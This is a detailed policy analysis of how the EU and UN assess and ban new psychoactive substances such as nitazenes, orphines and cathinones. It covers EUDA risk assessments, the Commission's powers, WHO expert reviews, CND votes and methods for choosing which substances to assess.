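Consulting national experts accounts for only part of this time. The written consultation on isotonitazene ran from 2 to 23 June 2020, and the Commission adopted the ban 71 days after the consultation closed, according to the dates in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2020/1687* (2020). For the next two directives, the gap was 63 and 58 days. Translation and internal legal checks probably took up some of that time, but the Commission could presumably prepare for both in advance, since the risk report arrives on a predictable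 date.

The right of objection has delayed every ban by at least two months, although neither Parliament nor the Council has yet used it to stop one. In May 2022 Parliament extended the objection period for the directive on 3-MMC and 3-CMC by two months, then raised no objection, according to Parltrack's *Inclusion of new psychoactive substances in the definition of 'drug'* (2022). Because of the extension, the directive took 133 days to reach the Official Journal.

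The six-month limit for national laws also saves less time than it appears to, because it starts only when the directive enters into force, whereas the old one-year limit ran from the Council's decision. Counted from the Commission's decision, states have had 271 to 337 days. The four files took 365 to 450 days from risk report to the deadline for national laws, compared with 494 for mephedrone. A comparison with one old case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the reform cut the time from initial report to risk report by more than half, and the time for the legal steps that follow by only about a fifth.

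### How much power does the Commission have?

The Commission now decides both whether to request a risk assessment of a drug and whether to adopt a ban. A majority of member states can force the agency to write an initial report, but not to carry out a risk assessment. Under the 2005 rules, if the Commission declined to propose a ban, any member state could propose one to the Council. The 2017 directive doesn't allow this. This gives a body that nobody elects directly a lot of influence over a measure that can send people to prison.

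In 2020, 2021 and 2022 the Commission did not invite public comments on its drafts for adding drugs to the annex. It described adding a drug as "a technical act" that left it with "limited discretion", because the decision rests on the Scientific Committee's report. This argument is only partly convincing. The committee supplies the scientific findings, but whether a harm is severe enough for criminal law depends on values as well as toxicology. The directive also expressly allows the Commission to refuse a ban, so the committee's report can hardly settle the matter. Inviting comments need not have delayed the bans much, since the Commission could have collected them in the two months or so after the expert consultation closed.

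A better defence of the Commission's power is that Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time. Its current five-year term also ends in November 2027 unless both let it continue. Neither has objected to the Commission's choices so far, which could mean that they agree with them or pay little attention to them. Agreement is at least plausible, because many governments had usually banned the drugs before the EU acted. Twenty-two member states already had some control on 3-MMC, and 21 had some on 3-CMC.

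National bans were less common for isotonitazene, which only five member states controlled in some form. There was also little evidence of harm in Europe: countries had reported no confirmed non-fatal poisonings and two deaths, one in Germany without any details and one in the United Kingdom in which several other substances were present. The case for a ban rested largely on the drug's high potency and its close resemblance to etonitazene and clonitazene, two opioids already under UN control. Since laboratories did not routinely look for isotonitazene, these were good reasons not to wait for more deaths.

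The "severe risk" test can seem too strict, because a drug that does moderate harm in many countries does not meet it, and the EU has had no milder restriction to offer since the 2013 plan failed. Governments can answer that they remain free to restrict such a drug at home, and that EU criminal law should be reserved for serious dangers. That answer is fair for a drug sold mainly in one country, but weaker for one sold online from a country where it is still legal.

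The test can also seem too loose, because the Commission has weakened it in practice. Under the directive, harm is life-threatening if a drug is "likely to cause" death or severe disease. In the 2022 directive on 3-MMC and 3-CMC, the Commission called the harm life-threatening because the drugs "may cause" death or severe disease, and it used the same wording for 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC in 2025. Almost any stimulant may cause death in some circumstances, so this wording excludes very little. The Commission could reply that nobody can show what a new drug is likely to do until many people have taken it, and that similar drugs are the best guide available. That would justify acting early, but the Commission could say openly that it is acting as a precaution, as the Council did with mephedrone.

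## How does a new substance come under worldwide control?

An EU ban has no force in the countries that supply the European market. For example, the Dutch imports of 2-MMC came from India, where an EU directive could not make production a crime. A listing under one of the UN drug conventions applies in more countries, because almost every country is a party to them. The listing process starts with UNODC's Early Warning Advisory, moves to an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO), and ends with a vote by the 53 member states of the CND.

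### What the Early Warning Advisory counts

UNODC set up its Early Warning Advisory in 2013. Laboratories and national authorities send it their findings in any of the UN's six official languages, and governments add more through a yearly questionnaire on drugs. The advisory's database covers each substance's chemistry, the countries that have found it and, where known, its effects and toxicity. UNODC says anyone can see the totals online, but only registered users can see the details.

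On 6 August 2026 the database held 1,525 substances, reported by 155 countries and territories. This total includes every substance reported so far, even those that left the market long ago. The yearly figure better reflects current conditions, but it is easy to misread because it counts each substance reported that year equally, whether one laboratory found it once or it was found on every continent.

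Many of the substances counted are also no longer new and are already controlled. UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025) lists ketamine, a long-established anaesthetic, as the most widely reported substance, found by 78 countries and territories. Forty had found mephedrone, fourteen years after Britain banned it and nine years after it came under worldwide control.

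The count for a given year also keeps growing after the year ends. In October 2025 UNODC put the 2024 figure at 688 substances, 101 of them new, and warned that it might rise because data were still coming in. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) gives 755, 118 of them new. The number of new substances grew by 17% while the total grew by 10%, perhaps because laboratories take longer to identify a drug they have never seen.

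By August 2026 UNODC had recorded 698 substances for the 2025/6 period. This figure is preliminary and will probably rise too, so the drop from 755 does not necessarily mean that the market has shrunk.

The advisory can show a drug spreading across countries in a way that no national system would detect. For instance, nine countries on five continents reported the opioid protodesnitazene in the 2025/6 period. But only 33 countries reported any of the 110 substances that were new in that period. According to *Plenary* (2026), from CND Blog's informal notes of the commission's meetings, Ghana told the CND in March 2026 that uneven monitoring limits the evidence for international control. A drug that spreads mainly in countries with few laboratories may therefore look rarer than it is.

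### How a drug reaches the expert committee

UNODC passes its data to WHO, which uses them to help choose substances for review by its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD). The committee consists of independent experts and in recent years has met once a year, in October.

A state or the CND can ask for a review of a drug, as Bolivia did for coca leaf in 2023, and WHO can also put a drug forward itself. According to WHO's *47th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents*, new substances are usually reviewed because WHO has received information that the drug is being made clandestinely and poses an especially serious risk to public health.

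The committee carries out two kinds of review. A preliminary review, or pre-review, only settles whether the evidence justifies a full one. A critical review examines the full evidence and can end in a recommendation for control. UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) lists the agenda for the meeting of 19 to 22 October 2026:

| Review | Substances |
|---|---|
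| Critical | Cychlorphine and spirochlorphine (orphines), etomethazene (nitazene), desalkylgidazepam and ethylbromazolam (benzodiazepines) |
| Preliminary | Etomidate and medetomidine (anaesthetics) |

The extra step for the anaesthetics makes sense because doctors or vets use them, and controls could make them harder to obtain. But it delays any decision on control. If the committee keeps to one meeting a year, a drug that had its preliminary review in October 2026 can't have a critical review before October 2027 or a vote before March 2028. The United States told the CND in March 2026 that medetomidine was already appearing in the illicit drug supply.

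Members of WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence receive a review report on each substance, and WHO sends governments a questionnaire. The committee's sessions are closed, but outsiders can send a written statement or ask to speak at an online public information meeting. WHO's *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2026) lists 16 October as the deadline for statements, three days before the committee met. Closed sessions may protect the experts from lobbying, but the late deadline is harder to defend because it leaves members little time to check anything new in a statement.

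The recommendations then take months to reach a vote. After the October 2025 meeting, WHO wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 27 November and presented its recommendations in early December to the CND, which voted in March 2026. On the same timetable, any recommendation from the October 2026 meeting would go to a vote in March 2027.

### Two conventions, two legal tests

The committee has to apply the test of the convention that fits the drug. Opioids normally fall under the 1961 convention, while stimulants, sedatives and synthetic cannabinoids fall under the 1971 one. The two treaties differ at almost every step:

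| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | The drug is liable to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to a listed drug, or people can convert it into one | The drug causes dependence and harmful effects on the nervous system, or resembles a listed substance in abuse and ill effects; and there is enough evidence of an actual or likely public health and social problem |
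| Majority | More than half of the votes cast for or against | Two-thirds of all members, or at least 36 votes |
| The CND's options | Accept or reject WHO's recommendation | Accept it, reject it or choose another measure |
| Factors beyond health | None listed | Economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors |
| Provisional control | The CND can order it | States need only consider it |
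| Start of control | When a state receives notice of the decision | 180 days after the notice |

Under the 1961 convention, a new substance's resemblance to a drug already under control can be enough to control it too. One example is the committee's case for controlling N-desethyl etonitazene, reprinted in the US Food and Drug Administration notice *International Drug Scheduling* (2026). Laboratory studies showed that the drug acts on the same receptors as morphine and fentanyl and is more potent. At least ten countries had found it, and at least three people had died with it in their bodies. But nobody had done a controlled study of dependence in animals or humans, and the extent of use was unknown.

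Two sentences in that summary describe overdoses and fake medicines involving a different nitazene, N-pyrrolidino etonitazene. This may be a drafting error, and the case for control doesn't depend on those sentences. But governments rely on these summaries when they prepare to vote, so someone should have caught the discrepancy.

Under the 1971 convention, WHO must also find enough evidence of a public health and social problem. For HHC, the semi-synthetic cannabinoid, the evidence included people who had sought treatment for dependence and hospital patients with no other drug in their bodies. UNODC's Tox-Portal contained no HHC cases, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends five NPS and one medicine for scheduling* (2025), so WHO evidently draws on much more than the advisory.

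A new benzodiazepine must meet a stricter test than a new opioid, needs a larger majority and comes under control later. This may suit the average danger of the two groups, since potent opioids can kill very quickly. But the difference comes from two treaties negotiated a decade apart, and it would also delay control of an unusually dangerous sedative.

### What the committee can recommend

After a critical review, the committee can recommend adding a drug to a particular schedule, leaving an existing listing unchanged or keeping the drug under surveillance. It can also postpone its opinion, as it did with 3-MMC in 2016.

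In October 2024 the committee reviewed eight substances and recommended six for control. It kept the other two, 3-OH-PCP (a relative of the anaesthetic PCP) and the cathinone N-ethylheptedrone, under surveillance. UNODC had reports of 3-OH-PCP from 28 countries and territories and of N-ethylheptedrone from 31, while only six had reported etonitazepipne, a nitazene that the committee recommended for control. The Tox-Portal held just seven cases involving the two drugs under surveillance: six hospital admissions and one death.

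A drug under surveillance stays uncontrolled under the conventions while WHO waits for more evidence, but this doesn't mean that the committee considers it safe. WHO had the opioid 2-methyl-AP-237 under surveillance before the committee recommended it for Schedule I of the 1961 convention in October 2022. Sellers can use the waiting time to expand. But many new drugs disappear without any international action, and listing those would burden researchers and customs officers for little benefit.

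### How the commission votes

Abstentions have different effects under the two majority rules. Under the 1961 convention, they don't count, so a drug could in theory come under control with a handful of votes in favour and fewer against. Under the 1971 convention, a listing needs 36 votes out of the whole membership of 53, so a state that abstains or stays away has the same effect as one that votes against, and 18 such states could block a listing.

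Recent votes have not come close to that:

| Session | Substance | Convention | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | N-pyrrolidino protonitazene | 1961 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2025 | N-pyrrolidino metonitazene | 1961 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2025 | Etonitazepipne | 1961 | 49* | 0 | 0 |
| March 2025 | N-desethyl isotonitazene | 1961 | 49* | 0 | 0 |
| March 2025 | HHC | 1971 | 48* | 0 | 1 (United States) |
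| March 2025 | Carisoprodol | 1971 | 48 | 0 | 2 (Brazil, United States) |
| March 2026 | N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | 1961 | 48 | 0 | 1 (Qatar) |
| March 2026 | N-desethyl etonitazene | 1961 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | MDMB-FUBINACA | 1971 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 figures come from CND Blog's *Plenary — Wednesday morning session* and the 2026 figures from a United Nations transcript. Where the blog's notes give no official total, the figure is a count of the countries they list and is marked with an asterisk. These counts may be slightly off. For carisoprodol, the chair announced 48 votes in favour, but the notes list only 46 countries.

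Carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, was the only medicine among the nine, and the only one to meet open resistance. Brazil wanted to postpone the decision. It had seen no problems with the drug, and said that control would require new administrative measures and could have economic effects on legal uses. Under the 1971 convention, WHO's assessment is decisive on medical and scientific matters, but the commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The United States said it had been unable to vote to control carisoprodol or HHC, but that it already controlled both at home.

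States also prepare their votes differently. In the United States, the health secretary's recommendation binds the American delegation on substances proposed for the 1971 convention, but not the 1961 convention. The FDA accepted public comments on the 2026 proposals from 27 February until 5 March, four days before the session opened. WHO had sent its recommendations to the Secretary-General three months earlier, so the comment period could have been much longer.

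### When control begins

After a vote to control a drug, the date the decision takes effect depends on the convention and can differ between states. Under Article 3 of the 1961 convention, a decision takes effect for each state when it receives the Secretary-General's notice. Under Article 2 of the 1971 convention, it takes full effect 180 days after the notice. Within those 180 days, a state can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, but it must still apply some of them. Any party can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision.

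The 180 days start only when the notice is sent. The commission voted on HHC in March 2025, but control didn't begin until December, so the notice must have gone out around June. The nitazenes from the same session had no such waiting period, although states may still have needed time to change their own laws.

The 1961 convention allows faster action in emergencies. Once a state or WHO has proposed a drug for control, the commission can order all parties to apply the Schedule I controls until it makes a final decision. The 1971 convention gives the commission no such power and only requires states to consider provisional controls of their own when a drug appears to belong in one of the two strictest schedules.

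The commission voted on full control of all nine substances in March 2025 and March 2026 without first imposing provisional control. Provisional control adds little once the committee has reported, because the final vote is only months away. It would help most with an opioid proposed shortly before a March session. The committee would not normally review that drug until October, and the commission would not vote until the following March, so a provisional order could bring control forward by a year. But the commission would have to act without the committee's advice, and might later have to withdraw controls that the evidence did not support.

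### Is the yearly cycle too slow?

At the March 2026 session, Japan and Singapore stressed the need for timely action. The meeting schedule alone can cause long delays. A drug that first attracts attention in November, having just missed the committee's meeting, would wait eleven months for a review and another five for a vote. If it fell under the 1971 convention and the notice took as long as it did for HHC, control would begin about two years after the drug first attracted attention.

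The time between a drug's first report and the vote can exaggerate the delay, though. According to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026), countries first reported N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in 2024, N-desethyl etonitazene in 2021 and MDMB-FUBINACA in 2015. The interval for MDMB-FUBINACA was eleven years, but the UN system reacted fairly quickly once the drug began to spread. Only four countries reported it in 2023, compared with 17 in 2024, and the committee reviewed it in October 2025.

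Capacity is a more serious problem. UNODC's database grew by 129 substances in ten months, from 1,396 in October 2025 to 1,525 in August 2026, while the commission placed three under control. UNODC reported a total of 1,444 around the time of the March 2026 vote.

UNODC argues that the commission doesn't need to control every new substance. Justice Tettey, the head of its laboratory branch, told the commission in December 2025 that it had controlled 89 of the most harmful and persistent ones since 2013. Tettey added that these decisions had helped to slow the rise in new drugs, according to CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025). Controlling only some substances is reasonable, since most new ones don't last long. It is hard to confirm that the controls slowed the rise, because the number of substances reported in 2024 was the highest yet and nobody knows how many there would have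 been otherwise.

Some states want the UN to control whole families of drugs. Indonesia called for more discussion of this in December 2025. China already controls nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as groups, and the United Kingdom has a generic ban on nitazenes. Since 2024 Singapore has gone further by basing control on a substance's capacity to affect the mind instead of its chemical structure, with exemptions for legitimate uses. A group listing would save the committee many separate reviews, but it would also cover substances that nobody has tested. Kenya reminded the commission in March 2026 that scheduling affects research, access to medicines and human rights, and asked for rigorous scientific assessment of any change.

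The painkiller tramadol shows why access to medicines makes some governments cautious. Nigeria says traffickers have flooded African markets with it and wants international control, and Kenya has asked WHO to evaluate it again. India has already controlled it domestically without waiting for the UN. But UNODC told the commission in 2026 that 7% of the world's population consumes 90% of the world's morphine-type painkillers, so in many countries the more common problem is a lack of pain relief.

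### Money and politics

The UN's financial crisis is affecting the bodies that run the system. At the March 2026 session, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how states apply the conventions, said it could not afford to print its report on the chemicals used to make drugs. The commission held a full day of meetings in English only, according to *Progress amidst uncertainty*, a report by the International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network that campaigns for reform. *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes* (2026) describes concern in December 2026 about UNODC's dependence on funds that donors earmark for particular purposes.

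More money would not solve everything, because the system also depends on what states report. In March 2026 the United States complained that fewer than half of them had sent the INCB their required drug estimates on time, and that a quarter had sent none. It also criticized international scheduling as inadequate because of its "voluntary nature". That criticism makes more sense for substances the conventions don't yet cover, such as xylazine and medetomidine, which the delegation had just mentioned. For listed drugs, WHO (2026) states that countries are required to apply the controls.

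Political disputes have disrupted the commission's other work more than its votes on new drugs. Governments can apparently still agree to ban a potent opioid with no medical use, even when they disagree on much else. IDPC reports that every resolution in 2025 and 2026 went to a vote, after decades in which members normally sought consensus. In 2025 the United States objected to references to WHO in resolutions, but it voted for all four of WHO's recommendations to control nitazene opioids that year.

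Agreement is harder to reach on drugs with established uses or a political history. In December 2026 Hungary disavowed its 2020 votes against two WHO recommendations on cannabis and acknowledged that it had broken with an agreed EU position. Jelsma (2026) also disputes the committee's own judgement, arguing in *The World Health Organization coca review* that its decision to keep coca leaf under control disregards scientific evidence and Indigenous peoples' rights.

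The commission has asked a panel of 19 independent experts to recommend improvements to the whole drug control system. The secretariat estimated that three in-person meetings, with reports in six languages, would cost about $900,000, but by December 2025 states had pledged only $487,000, enough for two meetings in English. According to IDPC's *CND Expert Panel invites contributions to independent review of UN drug policy* (2026), the final recommendations are due in 2027, two years before the commission's next high-level review.

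## How are a few substances chosen from hundreds?

The EU and the UN control only a small fraction of the substances they track. Most substances never reach a risk assessment, so a great deal depends on which ones officials pick out first. Figures from the EUDA show how quickly the numbers shrink:

| Stage | Substances | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Under EUDA monitoring | 1,050 | End of 2025 |
| Older substances found on the EU market | about 400 | 2024 |
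| New to Europe | 50 | 2025 |
| Initial report | 3 | 2025 |
| Risk assessment | 3 | 2025 |
| EU ban adopted | 3 | 2025 |

The last three rows come from the EUDA's account of its work in 2025, which also lists six public health alerts and advisories. The chapter on new substances in the agency's 2026 drug report does not give the number of substances under intensive monitoring. At least four were added between July 2024 and February 2026: 2-MMC, 4-BMC, cychlorphine and spirochlorphine.

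The rows do not follow one group of substances from start to finish. None of the three drugs that the Commission banned in 2025 was among that year's 50 new substances. Two of them, 2-MMC and 4-BMC, had been around for more than a decade. The EUDA therefore has to watch hundreds of older substances that could come back, as well as the new ones. It also depends on a few countries to find the new ones. Germany and Sweden accounted for 31 of the 50.

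Between May 2005 and November 2018 the system notified 676 substances, according to the EMCDDA's guidelines. Scientists assessed 23 of them, or 3.4%, and the EU banned 18 of those. At least four of the other five came under UN control. The status of the fifth is unclear because the guidelines' list of UN-controlled drugs doesn't quite match their list of the 23. Almost every assessed substance was therefore banned, in the EU or worldwide. The agency may have chosen well, or the assessments may have been lenient about what justified a ban, but either way the choice of drugs to assess largely determined which ones became illegal across the EU.

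### The five criteria

To decide whether a drug needs an initial report, staff at a substance review meeting apply the same five criteria as for intensive monitoring. On 13 April 2026 the agency applied them to two orphines. The results are in the EUDA's report on cychlorphine and the EUDA's *Spirochlorphine*:

| Criterion | What staff examine | Cychlorphine | Spirochlorphine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health problems | Nature, number, scale and timing of serious poisonings and deaths | Met: 31 deaths, 11 non-fatal poisonings | Not met: one death, two non-fatal poisonings of the same person |
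| Social problems | Nature, number, scale and timing of social harm | Not met: no specific information | Not met: no specific information |
| Seized material | Frequency, quantities, circumstances and timing of seizures | Met: 228 seizures, 6.46 kg | Met: 19 seizures, 7.31 kg |
| Pharmacology and toxicology | The drug's own effects, or those of similar drugs | Met: resembles two controlled opioids, brorphine and bezitramide | Met: same resemblance, and about as potent as fentanyl in early tests |
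| Potential for spread | Number, type and circumstances of confirmed finds | Met: 11 member states and Norway | Met: eight member states |

The counts come from the finished reports, so staff may have had slightly lower figures at the meeting.

The guidelines don't weight the criteria or set a pass mark. A drug doesn't have to meet the health criterion, as spirochlorphine shows. The social criterion may be almost impossible for a new opioid to meet, because many people who inject cychlorphine or spirochlorphine probably already depended on other opioids, and a lost job or home is hard to attribute to one drug among several. If staff don't find enough cause for concern, they keep the drug under intensive monitoring and tell the network, and they can assess it again later.

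The case for choosing spirochlorphine was weaker than the EUDA's conclusion suggests. The agency wrote that availability had increased since 2024. Seizures rose from four in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but the weight seized fell from 5.57 kg to 1.73 kg, and countries reported no seizures for the first three months of 2026. Slow reporting can't fully explain that absence, since countries reported 68 seizures of cychlorphine for the same months. Some laboratories don't routinely screen for spirochlorphine, so it could have been spreading unnoticed. The best argument for an initial report was the drug's potency, which made it dangerous even in small amounts.

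It is also unclear why the agency placed cychlorphine under intensive monitoring 18 days after the formal notification but took ten months to do the same for spirochlorphine. It gave the same reason for both drugs, "concerns about potential public health risks". Countries identified nine new orphines between 2024 and June 2026, and EUDA (2026) lists only these two as under EU investigation.

### Harmful, prevalent or persistent?

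UNODC's stated aim is to help governments and WHO identify the "most harmful, prevalent, and persistent" new substances. These qualities are often found in different drugs. Of the three that WHO recommended for control before the March 2026 vote, the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA was the most prevalent and persistent. By January 2026, 26 countries had reported it, the first in 2015, and UNODC had records of 112 toxicology cases. N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene had reached eleven countries and appeared in three post-mortem cases, while N-desethyl etonitazene had reached ten and appeared in one. A ranking by number of cases would have placed these two nitazenes far below MDMB-FUBINACA, although they belong to a family of very potent opioids.

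UNODC also publishes rankings based on spread alone. Its *Top ten globally most widespread newly emerged NPS in drug samples* (2025) sorts substances first reported in 2024 or 2025 by the number of continents on which laboratories have found them. The cannabinoid delta-9-THC acetate ranked first, found in 17 countries on five continents but in only 50 samples. The benzodiazepine ethylbromazolam ranked fourth, found in six countries and 534 samples. Sorting by number of samples would have put it first, though only a limited number of countries report how many samples they have tested.

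UNODC's ranked list of ten drugs, published in late November 2025, did not include cychlorphine, even though eight countries had already reported it, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). That was more countries than had reported seven of the ten drugs on the list. The list came out during the wave of cychlorphine deaths in Europe. Cychlorphine was due for full review by WHO's expert committee in October 2026.

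This is only a rough check of one list, and UNODC did not present the list as a ranking of danger. But UNODC suggested that knowing how widely these drugs had spread could help laboratories prioritise reference standards and tests. A laboratory that worked down the list would have prepared for several drugs found in fewer countries than cychlorphine, but not for cychlorphine.

### How weights change a ranking

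Multi-criteria scoring combines such measures by arithmetic. Experts score each drug on several criteria, decide how much each criterion should count, and add up the weighted scores. Here are three invented drugs, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Drug | Potency | Spread | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a rare and very potent opioid | 95 | 10 | 20 |
| B, a widespread stimulant | 20 | 90 | 40 |
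| C, a sedative with many confirmed poisonings | 50 | 40 | 80 |

If potency counts for 60% and the other two criteria for 20% each, A scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 63. Other weights give a different order:

| Weights (potency, spread, harm) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | C, B, A |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 63 | 38 | 54 | A, C, B |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 29 | 66 | 50 | B, C, A |

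Each drug ranks first under one of the three sets of weights, although the facts about the drugs don't change. C never ranks below second, so an agency with time for two assessments would choose it under all three sets and would only have to decide between A and B for the other assessment. If spread and harm are weighted equally, A moves into first place once potency has more than half the total weight.

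Missing data can matter as much as the weights. Suppose toxicologists don't test for C, so the experts enter its confirmed harm as 0. With equal weights, its score drops from 56.7 to 30, and it falls from first place to last.

Adding up scores also means a drug nobody takes can rank highly on potency alone. Experts could multiply potency by spread instead, but then a potent drug with few users would score very low, just when an early warning would be most useful.

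A formula lets outsiders see these choices and dispute them. The EUDA's yes-or-no findings are easier to make from poor data, but they don't show why three out of five were enough for spirochlorphine.

### Predicting potency and counting deaths

Potency is an attractive criterion because scientists can estimate it before anyone has died. A computer model trained on drugs of known structure and potency can predict a new drug's potency from its structure. Accurate prediction is hard because a small difference in structure, like the one between isotonitazene and protonitazene, can change the potency a lot. Laboratory measurements are slower but more direct, and the EUDA commissioned some for spirochlorphine.

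Even a correct estimate of potency doesn't show when, or whether, a drug will reach the market. Researchers predicted the misuse of nitazenes as early as 1975, partly because of their extreme potency, according to a paper quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Nitazenes on the Unregulated Market Predicted in 1975*. The drugs began to spread in Europe 44 years later. An agency that had acted on the prediction in 1975 would have spent decades watching for drugs that hardly anyone was selling.

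A fixed rule is simpler. For example, the EUDA could review any drug after ten deaths with confirmed exposure. Seventeen such deaths involving cychlorphine had occurred by the end of 2025, more than three months before the April review, so this rule could have brought the review forward if countries had reported the deaths promptly. But it would not have triggered a review of isotonitazene in 2020 unless it also counted deaths outside the EU. By then the EU had recorded two deaths associated with the drug, compared with 21 in the United States and Canada, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fight against drugs*.

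Choosing substances by weight seized would favour stimulants and almost never select an opioid. In 2024, five substances made up nearly 90% of the 55 tonnes of new substances that EU countries seized or recorded as imports: the cathinones 2-MMC, NEP, 4-CMC and MDPHP, and the cannabinoid HHC. All the synthetic opioids reported to the system weighed 35.5 kg, less than 0.1% of the total. Choosing by the number of countries reporting a substance would be less biased against opioids, but it could miss a drug that kills many people in one country before it spreads to others.

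A proper test of any of these methods would rank all the substances using the data available on a certain date, then count the harm each one did over the next few years. But the results would be hard to interpret. Intensive monitoring produces more reports on the drugs the agency has chosen, which makes the choices look better. Bans can have the opposite effect, because a dangerous drug removed from the market may later look like a false alarm.

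The EU banned isotonitazene in 2020, but from 2019 to 2024 UNODC received reports of only 30 toxicology cases involving it, compared with 120 for protonitazene and 110 for metonitazene. The EU may have picked the wrong nitazene, or bans on isotonitazene may have pushed sellers towards the other two.

### False alarms, misses and drugs that vanish

Investigating a drug that would have disappeared anyway wastes scarce time. For the cychlorphine report, the EUDA collected answers from 29 countries, five EU agencies and WHO, and in 2025 it had 129 staff for all its work. But missing a rare, very potent opioid can lead to deaths, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms, though not an unlimited number.

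Suppose that missing a dangerous drug is 20 times as bad as investigating a harmless one, and that an investigation would prevent all the harm. If *p* is the chance that the drug is dangerous, investigating is worthwhile when 20 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1 in 21 (about 5%). A mistaken ban is worse than a mistaken investigation, because it can obstruct research and push users towards something more harmful. If missing a dangerous drug were only four times as bad as banning a harmless one, the same calculation would justify a ban only when the chance of danger was above 20%. An agency can therefore reasonably monitor a drug intensively on evidence too weak for a ban.

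Many substances seem to fade without an EU or UN ban. According to the EMCDDA's guidelines, most of the 30 or so drugs notified between 1997 and 2005 had "a limited life on the drug market". Of the thousand or so substances that the EUDA was monitoring in 2024, only about 400 older ones turned up on the market that year, so more than 500 did not. The EU has banned 32 new drugs since 1997, and the UN commission had controlled 89 by December 2025. Even if all of those drugs were absent from the market in 2024, a rough estimate leaves more than 400 others that were absent without an EU or UN ban.

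The 400 substances may not all have disappeared on their own, since national bans covered some of them and laboratories may have overlooked others. Some could also return, as 2-MMC and 4-BMC did, so a laboratory that makes room for newer drugs by dropping one that seems to have disappeared from its screening list may miss its return.

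## How is a drug judged when little is known about it?

A drug that passes this selection goes to the EUDA's Scientific Committee, which normally has six weeks to assess it. The committee has to work from chemistry, laboratory tests and reports of harm, often in people who took an unknown dose of a drug they had misidentified. It hardly ever has the clinical trials a medicines regulator would use, in which volunteers take known doses and researchers compare them with people who took something else.

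### What assessors have instead of clinical trials

The first thing assessors know about a drug is its structure, so they compare it with drugs they know better. Under the EMCDDA's 2020 risk assessment guidelines, they may do this "only with great caution" and normally need several comparable drugs. Drugs with similar structures can act differently. For example, 2-MMC and mephedrone differ only in the position of one group of atoms, but in laboratory tests 2-MMC was about as potent as mephedrone at releasing noradrenaline and less potent at releasing dopamine and serotonin, according to the EUDA.

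Tests on cells measure how a drug acts on the receptors and transporters through which brain cells communicate. They are most informative for opioids. A drug that activates the same receptor as morphine will probably have the well-known effects and dangers of opioids, and the guidelines allow assessors to infer this if other evidence shows that the drug reaches the brain. Tests on cells can't show whether it does, or how much of it people take. The guidelines therefore treat activity at a receptor as a hazard, meaning a potential to cause harm, and require more evidence before assessors conclude that a drug causes dependence.

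Animal studies can provide some of that evidence, for example by showing whether animals will perform a task to get another dose. The guidelines rate the established behavioural tests as highly predictive, but warn against relying on a single unconfirmed study with a surprising result. Often these studies haven't been done when the committee meets, which is the bigger problem.

Poisonings and deaths are direct evidence of harm, but most of the people involved had taken several drugs, so it is hard to tell whether the new one was responsible. Nobody knows how many others took it without harm, so a count of deaths can't give the risk per user. Drug seizures show that a drug is available but provide little evidence of how dangerous it is.

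User accounts describe effects that no instrument measures, but they are only as reliable as the seller's label. Of the 2-MMC samples that drug-checking services reported up to 2024, about 1,500 had been sold as something else, mostly 3-MMC, so an online review of "3-MMC" from those years may describe 2-MMC. Still, user accounts showed that some people took more 2-MMC because it lacked the feeling of closeness to others that they expected from 3-MMC. Laboratory tests could not reveal this danger, which could make a weaker drug riskier than a stronger one if people keep increasing the dose.

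### How the EUDA reaches a conclusion

The committee has to judge whether the drug has spread significantly, whether its harm to health is life-threatening and whether its social harm is severe. These questions match what the Commission must consider before a ban. The guidelines prescribe a "weight-of-evidence" method. EUDA staff first collect the evidence in a technical report and rate the reliability of each piece. Committee members, who can disagree with these ratings, then group the evidence into lines, such as laboratory tests or poisonings, and consider how strong each line is and whether the lines agree. There is no formula for combining the lines. The guidelines name expert judgement as the principal method because data and time are short.

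For each risk, members judge how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They must explain what they mean by words such as "rare" or "serious". They also consider the circumstances of use, such as whether people inject the drug or take it alone. These include the drug's legal status, since a ban can make supplies less pure and patients less willing to admit what they took.

The guidelines, like the 2017 law, no longer list the wider consequences of a ban among the subjects to assess, but the EMCDDA's 2021 *Risk Assessment Report 3-CMC* still covers them.

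EUDA reports grade each poisoning by how certain it is that the person took the drug:

| Exposure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A laboratory found the drug in the person's blood, urine or other biological sample |
| Probable | A laboratory found it in a sample linked to the case, and the person probably took some of that material |
| Suspected | Only a name, given by the patient or someone else, or read from the packaging |

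The lowest grade is unreliable when sellers mislabel a drug, because patients who name 4-BMC may have taken something else and those who took it may never have heard of it. For ten samples of 4-BMC from 2024, drug-checking services recorded which drug the buyer had wanted. Sellers had passed off eight as 3-MMC and two as mephedrone.

Even when exposure to a drug is confirmed, the drug may not have caused the harm. Countries can report that it caused or contributed to a death, but they often leave this information out. The guidelines recommend that forensic experts review the cases.

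The final report must answer each of the three questions and state how uncertain each answer is. The guidelines distinguish uncertainty caused by unreliable evidence, gaps in knowledge and crude measurement, but they set no limit on how uncertain an answer may be. The committee could conclude with high uncertainty that a drug is life-threatening, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was enough to justify a criminal ban.

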